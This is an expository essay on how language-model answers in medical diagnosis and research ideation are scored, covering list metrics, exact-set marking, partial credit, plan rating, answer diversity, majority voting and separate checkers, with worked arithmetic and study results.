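$$\text{recall}=\frac{|L\cap K|}{|K|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|L\cap K|}{|L|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

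*DDXPlus* (2022), a collection of synthetic patients for testing diagnostic programs, averages recall and precision over all its patients in this way. Exact-set scoring gives the model 1 if $L=K$ and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Calculation for the woman's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | embolism is not in first place | 0 |
| Top-5 | embolism is among the first five | 1 |
| Recall | 3 of the 4 on the key | 0.75 |
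| Precision | 3 of the 5 listed | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Exact set | the list and the key differ | 0 |

A researcher could honestly report this list as a complete success or a complete failure.

Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy on the same lists, since a diagnosis in first place is also among the first five. A model will therefore almost always list the correct diagnosis more often than it ranks it first. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Doctors who write ordered lists show such a gap too, so determining whether a model is unusually bad at choosing requires comparing its gap with theirs.

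F1 gives a missing disease and a superfluous one similar weight, which is rarely what a doctor wants. Deleting asthma and COPD from the woman's list would raise its F1 from 0.67 to 0.86. Adding the collapsed lung, which can kill her, would raise it only to 0.80. A weighted version corrects for this:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

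With $\beta=2$, which gives recall more weight, the list with the deletion scores 0.79 and the list with the addition scores 0.91. Which list scores higher therefore depends on $\beta$, and whoever chooses it is making a medical judgement about how bad an omission is.

### The cost of all-or-nothing marking

Under exact-set scoring, a model is less likely to pass a question that has more items. If it judges each of $n$ items correctly with probability $p$, and the items are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $p^n$. With five items at 90% each, that is $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so the model fails 41% of the questions. Real mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases, which makes perfect answers somewhat more common than $p^n$, but the drop is still large.

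Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, measured this drop on 1,604 questions that each had several correct options. The subjects ranged from news and law to biomedical papers, and none of the questions was a patient case. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 27 models they evaluated. On average, 87.5% of the options it ticked were correct and it found 81.2% of the correct ones, yet it got only 41.8% of the questions entirely right. (Non-expert humans managed 17.9%.)

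Nearly all the models ticked too few options. When the researchers told three of them how many options were correct, the average share of perfect answers rose from 33% to 54%, while precision hardly changed. Much of the failure therefore came from misjudging how many options to tick. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers train and test models mostly on questions with one right answer. Judging the number correctly matters much less in a real listing task, where a doctor can ask for ten diagnoses and ignore the last four.

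Exact-set scoring in effect turns a listing task into a deciding task. The model must decide whether each disease belongs on the list, and it loses the mark for an extra suggestion that a doctor would dismiss in seconds, just as it would for a missed embolism.

### What counts as a match

All these scores also depend on when two diagnoses count as the same. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which tests a group of cooperating models on 570 short vignettes, counts a proposed diagnosis as a false positive unless it corresponds to a term on the answer key. By this rule, "viral chest infection" would be as wrong as "migraine" for a patient with influenza.

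*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which arranges conditions in a four-level tree. It adds all the branches above each diagnosis, then computes precision and recall on the enlarged sets. Influenza and pneumonia share a chapter (respiratory diseases) and a section (influenza and pneumonia) but differ at the two finer levels. If the correct answer is influenza and the model offers only pneumonia, two of four entries match and the score is 0.5. Migraine would score 0 because it belongs to another chapter.

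In one study, 22 models each gave five diagnoses for each of 730 DDXPlus cases, and the same lists were scored by top-5 accuracy and by tree-based F1. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on both measures, but its top-5 accuracy was 0.84 and its tree-based F1 was 0.37. MediPhi, a small model tuned on medical text, ranked 20th on top-5 accuracy and second on tree-based F1, because its lists were often in the right area of medicine without including the exact disease.

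Lim and colleagues consider the tree-based ranking closer to clinical usefulness, but that is doubtful for a case like the breathless woman's. ICD-10 files pulmonary embolism under diseases of the circulatory system and pneumonia under diseases of the respiratory system. A model that suggested pneumonia, the condition a doctor is most likely to confuse with pulmonary embolism, would therefore get no partial credit, while one that suggested varicose veins would get some. A wrong diagnosis that is close to the right one can also lead to treatment as bad as a diagnosis that is far from it would.

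The older diagnostic programs had already shown that scores for the same lists don't move together. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, went back to the 105 hard cases that researchers had run through DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. The original comparison, *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, had found no program that was best on every measure. Berner and her co-authors calculated seven scores for each list:

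- whether the program's files contained the correct disease at all
- whether the disease was anywhere on the list
- whether it was in the first ten
- how relevant the listed diagnoses were, which resembles precision
- how much of the experts' own list the program covered, which resembles recall
- whether the program added diagnoses that the experts had missed
- how long the list was

In all four programs, lists that covered more of the experts' diagnoses were also more likely to include the correct one, which supports using recall as a stand-in for finding the disease. But relevance's links with list length and with useful additions varied between programs in strength or even direction. Readers therefore can't estimate from a program's relevance score how often it adds something new.

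Longer lists were no more likely to contain the correct diagnosis, even though reading further down any one list can only help. The programs may have produced their longest lists for the vaguest cases, where they were also most likely to miss the disease.

### When the models did worst at listing

All-or-nothing marking may partly explain why the models tested by Rao and colleagues did worst on differential diagnosis and best on final diagnosis. The study's 29 vignettes come from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, and follow each patient from the first complaint to treatment. The models answered five kinds of question: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. The researchers ran every case three times on each of 21 models, and medical students marked the 16,254 answers against the manual's answer key. The failure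 rate, which often exceeded 80% on differential diagnosis, is based on exact-set scoring, in which an answer fails unless it matches the key exactly.

News accounts disagree on the failure rate for final diagnosis. HealthDay (2026) puts it under 40%, which is compatible with a model getting only 61% of answers fully right. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the authors' own hospital system, Mass General Brigham, reports that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Both figures can be true if the 90% includes partial credit, since getting each of five options right 90% of the time gives 59% perfect answers. But the release compares its 90% with the 80% failure rate on differential diagnosis. If the first figure includes partial credit and the second counts any imperfect answer as a failure, the contrast looks far larger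 than it would under either rule alone.

It takes some arithmetic to confirm that the paper's accuracy figures give partial credit. The paper sums up each model in a score called PrIME-LLM. The researchers plot the model's accuracy on the five kinds of question along five axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by the largest area possible. With evenly spaced axes, each neighbouring pair encloses a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so

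$$\text{PrIME}=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}.$$

If accuracy on differential diagnosis counted only perfect answers, it would be below 0.2, and the overall score could not exceed $(0.2+1+1+1+0.2)/5=0.68$ even with perfect marks on everything else. Grok 4 scored 0.78, so partly correct answers must have earned some credit.

The formula itself also widens the gaps between models' scores, which weakens the case for using PrIME over plain accuracy. Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME exposes differences that accuracy hides, because the models' PrIME scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78 while their overall accuracy fell between 0.81 and 0.90. But a model with the same accuracy $a$ on all five kinds of question scores $a^2$, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a similarly wide range. The two measures also rank the models almost identically.

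Partial credit narrows the gap in accuracy between differential and final diagnosis but doesn't close it. In the researchers' regression, which allows for differences between cases, accuracy compared with diagnostic testing was 8 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis, 5 points higher for management and 13 points higher for final diagnosis. Peter Attia MD, a physician's newsletter, puts accuracy at about 75% for differential diagnosis and 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management.

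In an earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), Rao, Pang and colleagues gave 36 vignettes from the same manual to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They used no all-or-nothing rule and awarded a point for each correct choice within a question.

| | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, answers not fully correct | over 80% | under 40% | over 40 points |
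| 2026, accuracy relative to diagnostic testing | 8 points below | 13 points above | 21 points |
| 2023, one point per correct choice | 60.3% | 76.9% | 16.6 points |

The all-or-nothing rule could therefore explain about half of the 2026 gap in failure rates, perhaps somewhat more. It can't explain the other half.

Arya Rao, the lead author of both papers, has an explanation for the rest. She told her hospital's press office that the models are great at naming the final diagnosis once the data is complete but struggle at the open-ended start of a case, when there is little information. The order of the questions fits this explanation. According to the 2023 paper, a model answers the differential questions from the patient's history and examination alone, but also has the test results when it gives the final diagnosis.

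But if scarce information is the reason, we can conclude little about listing itself from the result. To separate the effect of listing from that of scarce information, researchers would also have to ask for a single diagnosis before any test results. The models might do even worse at that than at the list, since naming the right disease on little evidence is harder than including it among several.

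The 2026 paper also claims that the models settle too early on one answer where doctors would keep several open. The failure rate can't show this, because a model fails the question whether it keeps too many diseases open or drops them too soon. The finding by Xu and colleagues that models select too few options gives the claim some support, although it comes from other subjects. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT erred in both directions, sometimes refusing to give any diagnosis and sometimes recommending tests or treatments the patient did not need.

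The researchers left optional reasoning modes switched off, so the models probably did not perform at their best. The researchers also gave a model the information for the next step even when it had failed the differential, so it could reach a good final diagnosis without relying on its own poor list.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found the opposite order with a different scoring method. It compared quality ratings for each part of the ward-round records that language models and physicians wrote for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's differential diagnoses averaged 4.98, close to the maximum, but the physicians were significantly better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in the differential without naming it as the main one. This is what one would expect from a model that is good at suggesting possibilities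 but bad at deciding between them. However, quality ratings favour long lists, because a reader who isn't counting errors takes an extra disease as a sign of thoroughness.

### Marking a plan

Later tests or the course of the illness usually show what disease a patient had, but nothing comparable shows which plan was right. Suppose the breathless woman has to wait an hour for her CT scan. The hospital team gives her an anticoagulant at once, but a model advises waiting for the scan because she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year. Both choices are defensible, so whether the model gets any credit depends on how the researchers score its answer.

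Concordance scoring compares the plan with what the treating clinicians did. The model gets no credit for its advice to wait, and *ClinEnv*, which scores plans this way, acknowledges that a clinically reasonable alternative may count as a miss. The method is easy to apply because hospital records supply the answers, but it limits how high even a good model can score, and that limit is unknown. If two good doctors choose the same action in only 60% of cases, an equally good third doctor will match the record about 60% of the time, so a model that scores 55% is nearly as good as they are. Concordance scoring also rewards a model for repeating the clinicians' mistakes.

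Under a looser scoring rule, like the one researchers used for Watson for Oncology, a reasonable alternative is no longer marked wrong, but the test then measures how well the system produces a shortlist instead of how well it decides.

Specialists write an expert checklist in advance, listing what a good plan should contain, and a marker ticks off each point the model's plan meets. A model that advises waiting for a good reason scores zero if the point is "starts an anticoagulant", but gets the mark if the point is "starts an anticoagulant or gives a good reason to wait". A reasonable alternative therefore counts only if the specialists thought of it beforehand or worded the point loosely enough to allow it.

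Loose wording leaves more to the marker's judgement. Markers disagree more about advice than about arithmetic, so an excellent plan can lose marks because of their disagreements. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians made 1,296 checklist judgements on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers compared each physician's marks with a reference based on the other two. Agreement, measured by a version of F1 in which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.96 for calculations and 0.81 for clinical recommendations. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) used a separate checklist for each patient, and pairs of experts agreed on 69% to 78% of the points, depending on the aspect they were judging.

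For harm ratings, specialists judge how much harm the patient might suffer from each action, or from leaving it out. If they think an hour's delay is safe for a woman with a recent ulcer, a model that advises waiting loses little or no credit, even though the hospital team did something else. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated actions in this way and labelled some as acceptable alternatives. Of the three methods, this is the fairest to a reasonable alternative, but it is expensive, and specialists can only estimate the harm because no patient receives the treatment.

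A rating scheme also has to score errors of omission, where the model leaves out an action the patient needed, separately from errors of commission, where it recommends a harmful one. *IatroBench* (2026) does this. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, while Mistral Large averaged 0.61 and 0.86. The totals, 1.22 and 1.47, are fairly similar, but a doctor would have to check the two models differently, looking mainly for gaps in GPT-5.2's advice and for both gaps and dangerous instructions in Mistral Large's.

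Raters can allow for reasonable alternatives and still score consistently. For *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians rated 40 runs of models working through cases, without knowing which model produced each run. They recorded missing key actions separately from clinically reasonable actions that did not move the case forward. Their ratings of overall quality agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.82, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

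Lists can be as hard to score as plans when the answer key is a set of reasonable diagnoses instead of one confirmed disease. *ER-Reason* (2025) reports that physicians who scored differential diagnoses from real emergency notes gave the same score only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. A low score may therefore partly reflect inconsistent scoring, whether it is for a list or a plan.

The scoring methods differ so much in strictness that a raw score for plans can't be compared directly with one for lists. The comparison means more if doctors take the same test, because their scores show how hard the questions and the marking are. The 2026 study by Rao and colleagues did not test any doctors, so its differential questions may be the hardest ones for anybody. In the management trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 and the physicians both averaged less than half the marks.

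## How a language model produces a list and what it leaves out

A language model is likely to be good at listing possibilities. Developers train it on textbooks, journal articles and web pages in which diseases appear next to their symptoms, so a symptom in the request makes the names of many diseases more probable. A list is useful if the correct disease appears anywhere in it, so the model doesn't need to rank the diseases well. After writing "pneumonia", the model usually names a different disease next.

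If the reader can dismiss wrong entries quickly, they do little harm, and a longer list is mostly a gain.

### Why more tries help

Suppose someone asks a model for one diagnosis and gets the correct one with probability $p$. If the person asks $k$ times and the tries are independent, all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one answer is right is 30% for one try, 83% for five and 97% for ten. A model that is usually wrong could therefore produce a set of answers that almost always includes the right one.

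Real tries aren't independent, because they all come from the same parameters and the same description of the patient. If the training text never connected these symptoms with the disease, asking again won't help much. Suppose $p$, the chance that one try finds the correct diagnosis, is 0.6 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but ten tries find the correct diagnosis in only about 50% of cases, and more tries can't raise that above 50%.

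Repetition is common in practice. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times for a list of diagnoses for each of 75 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Each list had about nine entries, and the four lists for a case had about 37 in total but only about 15 different diagnoses. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases, placed it in the first three in 42%, and included it somewhere in 68%. It therefore included the correct diagnosis about three times as often as it ranked it first, but left it out in about a third of cases.

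Doctors tend to write shorter lists than models do, which probably explains some of the models' advantage. In *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* (van Zanten, Boel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and 18 medical professionals, 12 of them physicians, read 55 referral letters about patients who had fainted. A committee settled the final diagnoses after a year and a half of follow-up. GPT-4o listed about four diagnoses per letter and included the final diagnosis in 75.9% of cases. The physicians listed 1.5 on average and included it in 48.6%, although they were told to name every plausible cause.

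The researchers then gave one point for including the final diagnosis and subtracted a quarter of a point for each wrong entry. On this score the physicians averaged 0.23 and GPT-4o about −0.07. But based on the published averages, GPT-4o would score higher than the physicians if the penalty were less than about 0.12 points. A penalty that small might be reasonable if a doctor can rule out the wrong cause by asking the patient one more question, but too lenient if ruling it out means implanting a heart monitor.

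### Rare diseases

The diseases a model lists depend partly on how much people have written about them, which differs from how common they are. In the Massachusetts cases, the odds that GPT-4 listed a disease were about 25% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of articles about it in PubMed, an index of medical papers. The odds were about 10% lower for each tenfold increase in how common the disease is. The hospital publishes its puzzling cases, so a common disease probably appears among them only in an unusual form, which may explain the lower odds. Still, the result suggests that a model could overlook a disease that few people have described, whether it is rare or just not interesting enough to publish.

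Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale and found that large language models had not reached the diagnostic accuracy of older tools. They used 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases, and described each patient with standard terms for the abnormalities that doctors had found or ruled out. They gave the same information to seven language models and to Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's abnormalities with the profile of each disease, much as INTERNIST-1 did. Exomiser can also use the patient's DNA, but the researchers withheld it. The table gives results for Exomiser, the best language model and the best of three models specialised for medicine.

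| Correct diagnosis | Exomiser | o1-preview | Meditron3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% | 19% |
| In the first three | 46.3% | 31.2% | 28% |
| In the first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% | 31% |

Lengthening the list from one entry to ten raised the share of cases in which it included the correct disease by 23 percentage points for Exomiser but only 13 for o1-preview. If o1-preview had merely ranked the right diseases too low, it should have caught up as the list grew, but it fell further behind. In most cases, the correct disease was not among the model's first ten, which is evidence against the claim that models are reliable at listing possibilities.

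The comparison favoured Exomiser in some ways. Several of the researchers helped to build it, and it was designed to take a set of standard terms as input, whereas a language model can also use the details of a written history. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better. Results also depend heavily on how the cases are written. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study by Flaharty and others, in which language models included the correct disease in their first ten suggestions for 81% to 89% of 63 genetic conditions. Those descriptions were like textbook entries, with two to five characteristic features each, but real patients with rare diseases rarely present so neatly.

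Kremer's comparison on rare rheumatic diseases, where language models beat older programs by a wide margin, also used written vignettes. Together, these results suggest that a model can often recognise a rare disease from a good description, but that a specialised program is a safer source of candidates when the doctor has only a set of findings.

### Dangerous diseases

Leaving out a disease is worst when the disease kills quickly. *EarlyDx* (2026) looks at six such conditions in emergency patients: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and bleeding in the gut. Recall for these conditions was 85% for Claude's lists and 75% for GPT-5.5's, and the general models matched or exceeded the clinician. Their precision was 25% to 28%. Claude raised at least one of the six conditions in 46 of 200 randomly chosen visits, while the records of 14 visits contained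 one.

*EarlyDx* considers this precision well below what clinicians would tolerate. That standard seems too strict for listing possibilities. Doctors find an embolism in a much smaller share of the patients they evaluate for one, so a warning that is right one time in four is not reckless. The records are also an imperfect standard for scoring, as *EarlyDx* acknowledges, because a model is penalized for raising a danger that a doctor would be right to check for and then rule out.

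*Green Shielding* (2026) reports a less favorable result, with all the models it evaluated covering few of the safety-critical diagnoses. The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of omission. A heart attack belongs on the breathless woman's list even though she turns out to have a clot. A model that leaves it out loses marks only if the answer key includes every disease a doctor should rule out, rather than just the diseases she has.

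Such keys are hard to write. Two clinicians reviewed the reference lists for 50 questions in *Green Shielding*, and for 56% of the questions, at least one of them found a safety-critical diagnosis missing. Explicitly asking the models for dangerous conditions improved their coverage but made their lists so much longer that they were considerably less useful, because a doctor given 30 dangers for every patient will soon stop reading them.

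A model can also list a dangerous disease without ranking it first. Four patients in the fainting study had a cardiac cause, the kind doctors most need to catch. For three of them, GPT-4o's first diagnosis was reflex syncope, a usually harmless type of faint. Van Zanten and colleagues judged safety by that first diagnosis alone, although they report that GPT-4o frequently put a cardiac cause somewhere on its lists. Their results therefore show a dangerous error in ranking, but the lists themselves may have been adequate.

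*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that 94% of a model's replies to clinicians in African primary care offered a new diagnostic insight. One clinician had diagnosed a woman with only a runny nose, and the model pointed out that her blood results indicated anaemia. About 15% of replies did not fully consider the alternatives, and another 1.6% had major gaps or misleading information. In one of these, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb.

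### How much the answers repeat

Asking a model several times, or asking several models, adds possibilities only if the answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers differ, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a social media page's motto. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then used another program to convert each answer into a series of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar these series were on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1.

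When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models did not add much variety, as answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family even produced the same motto word for word. With min-p, a method of picking words designed to add variety, 61% of pairs of answers still exceeded 0.8.

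In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think these figures make the models look more repetitive than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. The researchers sorted many of the original answers by idea and compared only those with different ideas. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. That share is much closer to the 61% than the original comparison suggested, but the 61% is still two to three times as large.

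We also don't know how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer's team collected answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river, but people have been making that comparison since Heraclitus. The team ran a small pilot to collect human answers but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that most participants had used a language model.

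Prompting a model for variety can make its most common idea less dominant, but it doesn't clearly add new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several wordings on 12 topics, including one that told the model to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different approach. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this could be due to chance. If the same held for diagnosis, fewer lists would start with pneumonia, but they might not include any new diseases.

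Models seem to fail on the same cases in medicine too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on hospital cases and reports a correlation of about 0.59 between models. Shared training data may be one reason, but some patients are also hard to diagnose. Either way, a second model catches fewer of the first model's misses than it would if their errors were independent. If two models each missed 30% of diagnoses independently, they would both miss the same diagnosis in 9% of cases. If their misses had a correlation of 0.59, that would rise to about 21%.

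Feldman's team compared DXplain with language models and found that they missed different cases. A different kind of program, such as DXplain, may therefore add more to a language model's list than another language model.

### Long lists of similar ideas

A list can be long, contain no duplicates and still be narrow. Ten entries for the breathless woman might be ten different lung infections. Each would be a reasonable suggestion, and all of them would be wrong if she has a clot. Neither counting the entries nor judging them one at a time would reveal the problem.

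*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares research ideas from nine language models with those in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each published paper, Chen, Zhao and Cohan identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave the models their titles and summaries, and asked for a new research idea. They then sorted the ideas by the kind of gap each one proposed to fill. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas proposed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The human researchers more often explained a result, measured something or looked for ways a method could fail.

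Many of the models' ideas looked fine individually. An automatic rater judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas to be slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones. A scientist reading five model-generated ideas might be impressed by each and only later notice that all five take the same approach.

The true gap may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages them to connect those papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas had not been through any similar selection.

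### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The best evidence on whether suggestions are as good as they look comes from two linked experiments. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 experts in language technology each wrote one research idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics. The researchers put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could be due to chance.

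The system's method was to produce a great many ideas and keep the best, which is the repeated-tries formula put to work. It wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, with instructions to avoid repeating earlier ones. Only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Say that one idea in a thousand is excellent. With 4,000 independent tries, the chance of getting at least one excellent idea is 98%, but with 200 it is 18%. The real loss may be smaller, because the team counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8, and Schaeffer's results suggest that such a cut-off can also remove ideas that differ. (The two teams used different programs to measure similarity, so the numbers don't carry over exactly.)

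For the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher received one idea at random and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The model had produced 24 of these ideas and the experts 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Other experts then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

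| Average rating (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four ratings. The model's ideas ended with lower scores on each, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once. The experiment shows that the model's ideas lost their initial advantage once people had tried them, but it doesn't establish that they were worse.

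Much of the drop probably occurred because reviewers had more to evaluate after the experiments. When they read only a proposal, they had to guess whether the method would work, and many assumed it would. One reviewer of a model's idea wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments were done, reviewers could check the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. Si and colleagues considered another explanation, that the researchers who carried out the model's ideas had weakened them. Six of the ideas included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they left out those six.

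The way the first experiment selected ideas may also have contributed to the fall. The model's ideas had beaten many others in comparisons of their write-ups, which favours ideas that read well, whereas most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot. Some fall was therefore likely once the write-up no longer counted. The experiment also covered only one model, from 2024, and only ideas about prompting language models, so the size of the fall may differ for other models and topics.

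High ratings from people who have only read a list are therefore weak evidence that its entries are good. The finding that 94% of replies in African primary care offered a new insight has this weakness, because it comes from judging the replies themselves. The studies that compare a list with a diagnosis established later are more convincing, though their results are often less favorable.

The experiment also shows that wrong suggestions can take a long time to rule out. A doctor can dismiss asthma in seconds, but the researchers who tried the model's ideas needed an average of 94 hours to find out how good each one was. At that rate, nobody can test the whole list, so someone has to choose from it before knowing which ideas are worth the effort.

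## How one answer is chosen from the list

A model that nearly always has the right answer among its suggestions can still be poor at picking it out. Researchers first measured this gap clearly in mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt each of 128 problems up to 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers also tried three automatic ways of choosing one answer from the attempts. With the method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

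The extra attempts added the right answer to the list for another 15% of the problems, but almost none of this gain carried over to the final answers.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose is to ask many times and take the most common answer. Suppose that a model, asked for one diagnosis for the breathless woman, names pneumonia 40% of the time, pulmonary embolism (the correct diagnosis) 30% of the time, and one of many other diseases the rest of the time. A doctor who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the right answer. If the doctor takes the most common of 100 answers, the chance falls to about 10%, and with 1,000 answers embolism is almost never the most common. Yet coverage, the chance that embolism appears at least once among the answers, rises to nearly 100%.

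Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that with enough tries, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems on which that answer is right. They checked this on 500 competition problems that a very small model had attempted 256 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts per problem.

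A vote can pick the right answer even when most tries are wrong. In the same data, the model was right in more than half of its tries on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. On many problems the wrong answers were all different, so the right one still got the most votes. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. This is a real worry in medicine, because many tries will mistake a rare disease for a common one that resembles it.

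Better models narrow the gap between coverage and the vote. Bay and Yearick also reanalysed attempts that Brown's team had collected on school-level word problems, where coverage reached 100%. The vote levelled off at 87% for the small Llama model and 97% for a model almost nine times its size.

Giving better answers more weight in a vote does not guarantee that a rare right answer will win. *Best-of-Majority* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that a weighted vote can keep falling short of the best answer no matter how many samples it uses, even if the quality scores behind the weights are exact. A common answer with a middling score can outvote a rare one with a perfect score.

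Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each question from a medical question-answering system built on a small model. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all eight initial answers agreed for 746 questions (59%), and were wrong for 100 of those (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably do better on both sets, but users still couldn't tell from the vote alone which unanimous answers were wrong.

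### Self-review and separate checkers

Another option is to have the model recheck its own answer. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the model wrote searches for evidence against each unanimous answer, the system retrieved documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents available. The model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3% to 6% of its right ones. This difference is useful, but most of the wrong answers remained. The team also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, and let the system decline to answer when the combined result looked doubtful. It then answered a little over half of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0% instead of 13.4%.

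A separate checker, usually a second model, avoids asking a model to mark its own work. How much it helps depends on how rare the right answer is. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a right one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the candidates it accepts, the share that are right is

$$\frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau+(1-p)\,f}.$$

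A checker might accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the candidates are right, 79% of those it accepts are right. If only 2% are right, the figure drops to 16%, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones.

Running the checker three times and taking the majority would raise that 16% to about 41% if its errors were independent, but they usually aren't. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge that wrongly approves an answer once will tend to approve it again, and so will other judges. Shared errors also limit schemes like the one in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), in which several checkers each approve or reject a different aspect of every candidate and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Such schemes should work to the extent that different checkers miss different mistakes.

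Checkers can still beat a vote by a wide margin. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a trained checker on problems where a model had produced both right and wrong attempts. The two sets of problems were Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and school word problems.

| Share of problems where the method chose a right answer | Trained checker | Majority vote |
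|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right attempts in the minority | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, right attempts in the majority | 99.5% | 99.1% |
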